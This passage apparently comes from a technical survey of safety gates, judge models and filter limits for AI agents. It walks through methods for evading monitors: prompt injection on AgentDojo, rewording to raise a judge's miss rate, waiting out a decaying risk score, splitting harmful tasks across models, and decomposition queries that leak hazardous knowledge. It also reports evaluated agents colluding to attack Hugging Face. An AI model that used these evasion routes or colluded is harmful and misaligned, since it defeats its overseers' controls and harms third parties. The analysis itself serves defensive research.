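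Rules that a gate can enforce may still be hard to analyse. Before installing a set of rules, an engineer might want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules that uses two counters which can go up and down and be tested for zero. Rules with two such counters can imitate any computer program, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

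The question can be answered for caps, quotas and revocation, provided the totals only rise and the rules compare them with fixed limits. Once a total has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis has finitely many cases. Recipients with separate caps don't affect one another, so analysing one of them is enough.

### Missed violations and false blocks

For judged rules, perfect information isn't available. The gate blocks an action if the judge's risk score for it reaches a threshold θ, and it can make two kinds of error:

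$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr(\text{score} < \theta \mid \text{violation}), \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \Pr(\text{score} \ge \theta \mid \text{no violation}).$$

In one of Ray's simulations, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and on 2.5 for violations. The best possible trade-offs for that judge are:

| Misses allowed | Threshold | Harmless actions blocked |
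|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43% |
| 0.25% | −0.31 | 62% |

The curve through all such pairs is the frontier. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no gate using the same information can do better than this frontier. Doing better requires better information, such as a second judge's score or the source of an instruction.

Ray used 123 pairs of tool calls to test how much the source of an instruction matters. The calls in each pair were identical and followed the same instruction, but one instruction came from the user and the other from something the agent had read, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the call can't tell the two apart. When the judges also received the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs, while a model with 3 billion parameters gave both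 calls the same score in 108.

A judge trained for one kind of harm may also do badly on another. The moderation classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a small set of tool calls that Ray put together, but only 54% of the hostile instructions in AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless items in each.

### A certificate that may block everything

An engineer rarely knows the two bell curves and has to set the threshold from examples. Ray uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that works for any distribution of scores. Suppose the agent takes *H* actions per task and the chance of letting through any violation during a task must be at most δ. The engineer collects *n* examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sets θ to the *k*-th lowest score, where

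$$k = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down.

With 99 examples, one action per task and δ = 5%, *k* is 5. If new violations resemble the old ones, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest example is at most 5%. This limit is an average over possible sets of examples, and the threshold from a particular set can miss more than 5% of violations.

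If *k* rounds down to zero, no threshold meets the target with certainty, and the method blocks every action. That does satisfy the guarantee, in the same way as a car that never moves. For a target of 5%, it happens with fewer than 19 examples. For tasks of 20 actions, it happens with fewer than 399, because each action gets only a twentieth of the permitted risk. (An engineer can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole tasks, but then needs enough examples of whole tasks that resemble the future ones.)

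Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. At a target of 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything. At 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations and falsely blocked 78% of the harmless requests. At 20%, it missed about 14% of the violations, though the true rate could be as high as 26%.

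These results reflect a shortage of examples as much as a weakness in the judges. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, which is too few for a 5% target however good the judge is. At 10%, the threshold had to be the lowest score among the examples, so a single violation that looked harmless could lower it a lot. The judges also received only the instructions, without the earlier steps of a task. On Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, where the violations were easier to recognise, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target with 6% misses and only 3% false blocks.

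The guarantee also requires that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them differ. Ray proves that if an attacker can change the text the judge reads and so raise the miss rate by up to η at each step, the bound on the risk per task grows from δ to δ + *H*η. With *H* = 20 actions and η = 1%, a 5% bound becomes 25%.

In a test of one such change, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate clearly rose for eight of eleven judges, by between 20 and 60 percentage points. It fell slightly for two of the other three, though chance could explain that. The worst case may be higher, since the test covered only one change at one threshold. An engineer who knows an upper limit on η can calibrate to a stricter target, but no established method finds that limit for changes in wording. Such changes don't affect the spending cap or the revocation rule,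 because neither uses the judge's reading of the text.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

A judge's error rates on a fixed list of actions would settle the matter if the agent stopped after a block. Most agents try something else. Ray therefore also put gates into a running system, in which Qwen2.5-7B worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks. Two models from the same family served as judges, the smaller one with a lower threshold:

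| | No gate | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| User tasks completed | 25% | 18% | 24% |

The 3B gate blocked 78% of all calls, harmful or not, which cut successful attacks by more than nine tenths. (Gemma's false-block rate is also 78%, but it measures something different.) In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the 3B gate still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26% to 16%. The 7B gate had little effect on task completion, but the overall change in successful attacks could be due to chance.

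Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the other three groups and compared them one by one. In 34, the attack succeeded only without the 3B gate, and in five it succeeded only with the gate. Ray treats those five as proof that blocking an action can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but the five cases could also reflect ordinary variation between runs, since the agent without a gate suffered 45 successful attacks in these episodes the first time and 38 the second.

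The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those cases. It concerns two agents whose first action is a violation half the time, and a judge that gives every action the same score. Without a gate, both agents behave identically, and their second action is always harmless. After a block, the first agent still does something harmless, but the second tries again, and its new action is a violation half the time. To stop every violation, the gate must block both agents' first actions and the second agent's next action too. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per task for the first agent and 1 for the second. Nobody could discover this difference from any number of logs recorded without a gate, or from the judge's error rates.

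When blocking affects later proposals, choosing a gate becomes a constrained decision process whose actions are to allow or to block. Ray solves a small example exactly. An agent makes a proposal and, if the gate blocks it, makes one more. The first proposal gets a high score in 40% of episodes. First proposals are violations 80% of the time when they score high and 20% of the time when they score low. All second proposals get the same score, but they are violations 60% of the time after a high first score and 2% of the time after a low one.

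With the risk per episode limited to 5%, the best gate always blocks both proposals if the first score was high. If the first score was low, the gate allows the first proposal at random about 35% of the time, and otherwise blocks it and allows the second. This blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per episode on average. A gate that doesn't remember the first score has to block 0.86, and a gate with a single fixed threshold has to block 1.14. The calculation requires knowing how likely the agent is to take each possible action after a block, and these probabilities are usually unknown for real agents.

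A gate can also be too strict to let a system recover. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a simulated power grid that started with overloaded lines and needed several actions to return to normal. A gate that allowed an action only if it left no overloads rejected every first step, and none of 21 episodes ended in recovery, compared with one when there was no gate.

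A gate that allowed any action unless it raised the total overload by much did better, with at most nine recoveries. Such a gate can accept a change in two lines' overloads from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, because the total falls, even though one line is now nearly twice as overloaded and the system may get stuck. Zhou and colleagues instead required that no new line become overloaded and that no existing overload get noticeably worse. All 21 episodes then ended in recovery, because the gate rejected such steps and the model kept proposing others. On their full set of 24 starting situations, the gap was smaller, with 120 recoveries out of 120 for their gate and 96 for a gate based on the total. Their gate first tries each action on an exact copy of the simulator, which an agent on the open internet can't do.

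### Theoretical limits on filtering by content

More examples and better judges would improve all these figures, but some theorems set limits that training cannot remove. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with models that write computer programs. Suppose a filter should block programs according to what they do, for example to stop malware. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, states that for any non-trivial question about what programs do, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program.

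The theorem assumes unlimited memory and requires a correct answer in every case. Real computers have finite memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't strictly apply to them, though predicting what a program will do is still hard in practice. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't analyse, but it will then block many harmless ones.

Their second theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden text in encoded form. Without information about which codes the user can decode, a filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

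The proof is valid, but it assumes that a filter must forbid any answer that could encode something dangerous. A reply about gardening could, but it hardly ever does. A filter that also reads the prompt may notice a request to encode the reply, although the first theorem limits what it can work out from complicated instructions. The result rules out a perfect filter that checks only outputs, but it doesn't give the miss rate of an imperfect one.

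Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, replace undecidability with a limit on computing time. Assuming that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve in practice, they prove that there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they describe a setting in which filtering outputs is also intractable. Because the result only shows that such models exist, it doesn't establish how often a given filter fails on a given product.

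A developer can reply that a deployed filter only needs to lower the risk. Glukhov and colleagues partly agree. They note that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and they recommend its usual tools, such as access controls and monitoring of users. The reply is convincing when each failure does limited damage and most people don't try to bypass the filter, but much less so when a single success would be a disaster and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, and a computer can check that limit exactly.

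## Combining safe steps and safe systems

The limit on attempts at the end of the previous section works because it counts attempts together instead of judging each one separately. Many safeguards check only one answer, task or agent at a time, so every check can be right while the combined result does harm. Control engineers have the same problem whenever two machines that are each safe on their own share a wire, a road or a room.

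### Two heaters on one circuit

Suppose two electric heaters share a circuit that can carry 15 A. Each heater has a control that keeps its own current between 0 and 10 A, so this range is forward invariant for each heater. If both run at full power, they draw 20 A and overload the circuit.

The controls keep each of the two currents, *i*₁ and *i*₂, between 0 and 10, and can do so forever, so they have not failed. The pair stays within a square, but the constraint is *i*₁ + *i*₂ ≤ 15, which excludes the corner of the square near (10, 10).

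In that example the heaters don't affect each other. When they do, even the separate ranges can stop being invariant. Put the heaters side by side, so that each warms the other, and suppose that a casing must never be more than 50 degrees above room temperature. Let *x* be the excess temperature of one casing and *y* that of its neighbour. Each minute the casing loses half its excess, gains 20 degrees from its own heating element and picks up a fifth of its neighbour's excess:

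$$x^+ = 0.5\,x + 0.2\,y + 20 .$$

A heater alone (*y* = 0) that starts at the limit of 50 falls to 45 after a minute, so the range from 0 to 50 is invariant for it. If both heaters start at 50, each reaches 25 + 10 + 20 = 55 after a minute, which is above the limit.

### Contracts between components

Engineers usually deal with this through **assume-guarantee contracts**. A contract states how a component's surroundings must behave and what the component will do as long as they behave that way. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to datasheets for electronic parts.

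For a heater, the contract could be "If the neighbouring casing is at most 50 degrees above room temperature, this one will be too." To keep it, the heating element may add at most *p* degrees a minute, where

$$0.5\cdot 50 + 0.2\cdot 50 + p \le 50 ,$$

so *p* can be at most 15. Each heater has to give up a quarter of its heating power because of what the other might do.

Each heater's guarantee relies on the other's, but the delay between cause and effect keeps the reasoning from being circular. A heater's temperature in the next minute depends only on its neighbour's temperature now. If both start within the limit, both are within it after one minute, and therefore after two, and so on. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) proves a result of this kind for continuous time by moving forward in short intervals, and *A contract negotiation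 scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) applies contracts to forward invariance. Without the delay the argument can fail, because two guarantees of the form "this heater stays within the limit if the other does" also hold when both heaters exceed the limit at the same moment.

With a contract, a designer needs to know little about the other components. For the casing, a bound on the neighbour's temperature is enough, however the neighbour's thermostat works. But whoever connects the components must know every way they affect each other and check that each guarantee covers what the others assume. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023), which applies contracts to a model of a power grid, notes that a false assumption removes every guarantee that relied on it. If one thermostat breaks and its casing reaches 80 degrees, the other heater goes from 50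 to 25 + 16 + 15 = 56, although it is working as promised.

The shared circuit needs a contract too. Giving each heater 7.5 A is always safe, but it leaves half the circuit's capacity unused whenever one heater is off. The heaters could instead read a meter and take whatever current is left. But if both are off and switch on at the same instant, both read 15 A free and each takes 10 A, overloading the circuit. To prevent this, they would have to exchange messages to reserve current before using it. Choosing between such arrangements is often the difficult part, and *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) describes designing contracts as much harder than using a given set of them.

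### Harmless answers with a harmful total

A single model can have the same problem over time. Suppose a company's payroll assistant is allowed to give average salaries but never one person's salary. A user asks for the average salary in a team of ten and gets 50,000. In a separate conversation, the same user asks for the average of the nine members other than Ana and gets 49,000. The user can now calculate Ana's salary as 10 · 50,000 − 9 · 49,000 = 59,000.

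Both answers obey the rule, so each transcript contains only acceptable answers, and the earlier proof that output checks give forward invariance still holds. But the harm is in what the person can work out by combining the two answers, and neither transcript contains that.

Glukhov and colleagues made the general argument in 2023 that a user who knows how the parts of something forbidden fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where it is harmless, and assemble them afterwards. Unlike their undecidability result, this argument applies even to a filter that never misjudges an answer.

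The natural remedy is to measure how much a user has learned. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, consider a question whose answer the user should not find out. If the user gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before talking to the model and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} .$$

A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% both multiply the probability by nine, so the logarithm alone would give them the same value. Multiplying the logarithm by $p_1$ gives about 0.02 for the first rise and about 2 for the second.

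They tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. An automated attacker that asked related, harmless-looking questions caused 1.5 to 2.4 times as much leakage as one that tried to jailbreak the model, and it triggered the safety filter less often. One of the four differences could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the filter missed a route to the information, but it doesn't measure the resulting danger, because choosing the right option in a test is far from being able to do something dangerous.

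The leakage from *k* answers has an upper bound. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, the total is at most

$$k\varepsilon + D ,$$

where *D* measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. *D* can be the larger part. Suppose a digit in the code of a safe is 7, and one answer reveals a randomly chosen 3 while another reveals the 4 that has to be added to it. Neither number alone gives any information about the digit, so ε is zero, but together they reveal it.

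When *D* is zero, the limit on the total leak is divided among the questions, so a limit of 1 over 100 questions allows each answer to leak 0.01. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple defence that sometimes returns the real answer and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst question could leak 0.5, the model may answer only 0.01/0.5 = 2% of the time, and honest users also lose 98% of its usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every defence of this kind trades some usefulness for safety, because knowledge that serves a harmful purpose often serves harmless ones too.

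They compare the situation with the history of privacy research. Removing names from a dataset did not make people anonymous, because others could combine the remaining facts with outside information. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that no one person's data affects them much. Even rounding shows why blurring can work well for numbers. If the payroll assistant rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, each may be off by 500, and Ana's salary could be anywhere within 9,500 of the calculated figure, but the averages are still useful. Blurring a set of instructions so that it helps one reader and not another is harder, which is why the defence above withholds whole answers.

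A system that enforces a total also has to know which questions came from the same person. Somebody with ten accounts has ten budgets.

### Guards that reset after each task

Some agents now work through many tasks unattended. After a person sets one goal, the software repeatedly looks for work, does it, checks the result and stores what it has learned. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that widely used guards start afresh with each task, while the agent's memory and work queue carry over, along with anything an attacker has put into them.

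If a guard has a 5% chance of failing on each task, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in *N* tasks is 1 − 0.95*ᴺ*, which is 51% for 14 tasks.

Real failures may not be independent. A guard with fixed rules that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time. In one of the tests by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded against an ordinary guard in 2.9% of five-task runs and in 6.2% of both ten-task and twenty-task runs. If failures had been independent, the five-task rate would have led to about 11% for twenty tasks.

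#### What the guard cannot distinguish

A second argument does not need independence. Consider everything the guard receives during a whole run, including any memories that the agent recalls. Suppose an attack and some harmless run produce exactly the same observations with the same probabilities. The guard's alarms depend only on those observations, so

$$\Pr(\text{alarm during the attack}) = \Pr(\text{alarm during the harmless run}).$$

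To catch 95% of such attacks, the guard would have to raise an alarm in 95% of such harmless runs. Neither a more capable model in the guard nor a longer memory for the same observations would change this.

The condition is strong, and resetting the guard does not guarantee it, because a recalled memory may reveal the attack. When the condition holds, the guard needs evidence it was not receiving before. In one of the attacks that Wu and colleagues test, the system refuses a request, which then comes back with a valid authorisation issued before the refusal. Both the request and the authorisation look normal. The guard can detect the problem only by comparing the authorisation's date with a record of past refusals.

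#### A risk record that does not fade

LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues built, surrounds an existing guard and keeps records for the whole run. One of them is a risk score ρ, which changes once per task:

$$\rho_i = \max(r_i,\; \gamma\,\rho_{i-1}) .$$

Here $r_i$ is the evidence of an attack found during task *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older evidence. The system blocks sensitive actions while ρ is at or above a threshold.

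Because the score fades, an attacker can wait for the block to lift. With γ = 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and evidence of 0.8, the score falls to 0.56 after one task without new evidence and to 0.39 after two, which lifts the block. The wait is just as short in a long run. LoopHarness therefore sets γ to 1 for the rest of the run once an attack breaks a rule that software can check exactly, such as the rule against resubmitting refused work. Vaguer suspicions still fade, so a judge's uncertainty about a few tasks does not restrict the agent permanently.

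Wu and colleagues tested these numbers with 200 attacks for each waiting time. When the score faded, no attack succeeded after one quiet task, but 97% succeeded after two. When the score did not fade, no attack succeeded after one, two or four quiet tasks.

#### The bound on unauthorised actions

They also prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised, irreversible actions in a run:

$$E[U] \;\le\; B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta} .$$

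The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, covers actions that break a written rule. A counter that nothing can lower stops the run when it reaches *B*, but up to *m* actions can happen between two checks, so the count may exceed *B* by up to *m* − 1. The last term covers actions that obey every written rule but that the operator would not have authorised. Only a judge can catch these. If the judge has at least a probability δ of noticing them in each affected task and stopping the run, the expected number of affected tasks is at most 1/δ, with at most *m* actions in each.

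With *B* = 5, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 10 actions, whether the run has a hundred tasks or a million. If δ is 0.05, the limit is 46. The first part needs no language model, so it holds even if the attacker controls the judge. The second part depends on a detection rate that must hold in every situation, which Wu and colleagues tested but could not establish. The limit is also on the average number of actions, and for some tasks a single irreversible action is too many.

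#### The reported results

The main experiment used 1,000 attacks of five types, none containing suspicious wording. The five comparison systems let through 88.4% to 97.6% of the attacks. LoopHarness let through one, or 0.1%, and still completed 96.9% of the target tasks in matching runs without an attack.

The effect is large, but it is weak evidence about attacks that Wu and colleagues did not think of. They aimed each type of attack at one component of LoopHarness and counted an attack as successful if it broke the rule that this component enforces. When they removed a component, at least 96% of the attacks aimed at it succeeded. The results therefore show that the components work as designed and that the other systems lacked the necessary records. Wu and colleagues ran each test with one random seed and one choice of models.

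The permanent risk score is also a weakness. An attacker who only wants to stop the work can break one rule on purpose, and when this attack was tested, no run completed all its tasks. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the score. Wu and colleagues suggest that an authorised person should be able to clear it, but the fallback would then depend on somebody being available.

### Safe models and agents in combination

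Several agents can fail together in the same way as the heaters. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and a second can send e-mail but can't read the records. If the first can write to the second, together they can leak the records.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general version. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires one ability from each. The paper calls its counterexample intentionally minimal and concludes that designing the components better cannot fix the failure. That is correct for components that engineers approve in isolation, but a contract could still prevent this particular leak, for example by letting the first agent send the second only an order number from a fixed list. If the agents exchange ordinary sentences, a judge has to decide whether each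 sentence contains private data, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that judge.

Testing some combinations of agents may not show whether others are safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two numbered families of agents. Each agent is safe on every input by itself, but an agent from the first family and one from the second do something dangerous together exactly when their numbers match. An engineer could therefore test one agent with 99 partners and still not know what it would do with the hundredth.

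#### A strong model and a weak one

People can also combine models whose developers have never been in contact. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A strong, well-trained model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model with poor safety training will do the harmful part.

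In one test, the task was to write computer programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B usually lacked the skill, so neither succeeded in more than about 3% of 300 cases. With the task divided between them, they succeeded in 43%. Llama 2 succeeded in only 3% when it did both parts, so the gain came from combining the models and not from dividing the work.

GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security expert checked them. The models are also several generations old now. Two of the other weak models succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own, so calling them "safe" is generous. The exact rates do not affect the central point, which is that the strong model produced only harmless programs, so a perfect output filter would have passed all of them.

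A contract can hardly cover this case, because the developer of the strong model would have to make an assumption about every other model that its users can run, including those released later. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use.

#### Agents that interact

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises organisations that deploy groups of agents to test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own evaluation. It lists risks such as feedback loops, accumulating errors, and failures that spread because many agents share a component.

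*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports failures that depend on how models pass information to one another. The models' joint answer can change with the order in which they respond, and later models may adopt an early judgment whether or not it is correct. Some systems satisfied a fairness measure by no longer doing their task. The paper calls the pattern of connections the primary determinant of safety. Its examples are good evidence that connections matter, but they don't show that how each model is trained matters less than the connections do.

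Any analysis of these systems has to include every channel between the agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

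### Whole systems or larger states

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in engineered systems, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, since an accident can happen while every component works as intended. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a fraudulent e-mail that asks its reader to open a link. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the model would have to stop writing e-mails altogether to avoid writing any of this kind.

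They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they make a weaker claim about accidents and other failures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, partly agrees but objects to general rules about where safety measures belong. It argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to decide case by case.

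In control theory, by contrast, if the state leaves out something that matters, an engineer can add it. The heaters become an ordinary safety problem once the state includes both currents. Ana's salary becomes one once the state includes everything a person has asked, and LoopHarness adds refusals and past evidence to the state in the same way. On this view, saying that safety belongs to the whole system just means that somebody has defined the state too narrowly.

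The reply is right in principle, but the computation grows quickly as the state gets larger, as it did for the grids in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Pandora's Toolbox* has a similar result for agents with limited resources. If *n* of them run together without requesting a dangerous program in the first *Nⁿ* steps, they never will, where *N* depends on the limits placed on each agent. With *N* = 1,000 and five agents, that is 10¹⁵ steps. Contracts are meant to avoid calculations of this size, but they require assumptions that the other parts will satisfy.

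Tracking a larger state also requires more information, much of it private. To limit what a user can learn in total, a provider would have to link the user's accounts and keep records of every question. To prevent the combination that Jones and colleagues describe, it would have to share those records with its competitors, and it would still miss models that people run on their own computers. AI as Normal Technology points out that reviewing an account's history afterwards is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because the reviewer may have hundreds of requests to go on. Such a review can lead to a closed account or a prosecution, but it comes too late to block the answers.

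Finally, something must be able to act on the larger state. The circuit for the two heaters would normally have a breaker, which cuts the power if the total exceeds 15 A. It needs no information about the heaters because all the current passes through it. There is nothing similar when a person copies text from one company's model to another's.

### Harms without an agreed limit

For some harms, nobody has agreed on what to measure or how much is too much, so even perfect records and unlimited computing power would not be enough. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* cites an expert report that lists labour market disruption, market concentration and environmental damage among the "systemic risks" of AI.

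Suppose 1,000 employers each use language models to replace 20 clerks. No employer has done anything unusual, and every output may have been a correctly completed form, but 20,000 people are now looking for the same kind of job. As with the heaters, the total causes trouble even though each part stays within its own limit.

The unemployment rate could serve as a state variable, since governments already measure it. To compute a safe set, an engineer would also need the dynamics, meaning how fast employers will adopt the technology and how fast new jobs will appear. Economists disagree about both. The threshold is a political question, because a rise of one percentage point may be acceptable to people who benefit from cheaper services and unacceptable to those who lose their jobs. There is no obvious fallback, because switching the models off would not give the clerks their old jobs back.

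A safe level of trust is even harder to define. Narayanan and Kapoor note that because software can now generate any image or video, looking realistic no longer shows that something is authentic. A single realistic picture of a landscape harms nobody, but millions of generated pictures give people reason to doubt genuine photographs. A survey could measure how much people trust what they see, but it isn't clear whether more trust or less is safer, because if more images are fake, people may be right to trust them less.

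Governments have settled similar questions for air pollution. They chose what to measure, such as the concentration of fine particles, and set limits after arguing about how much illness to accept and who should pay for cleaner engines. A factory can then install a filter that keeps its emissions within its share. Nobody has yet set a limit for jobs or trust that a developer could divide into shares.
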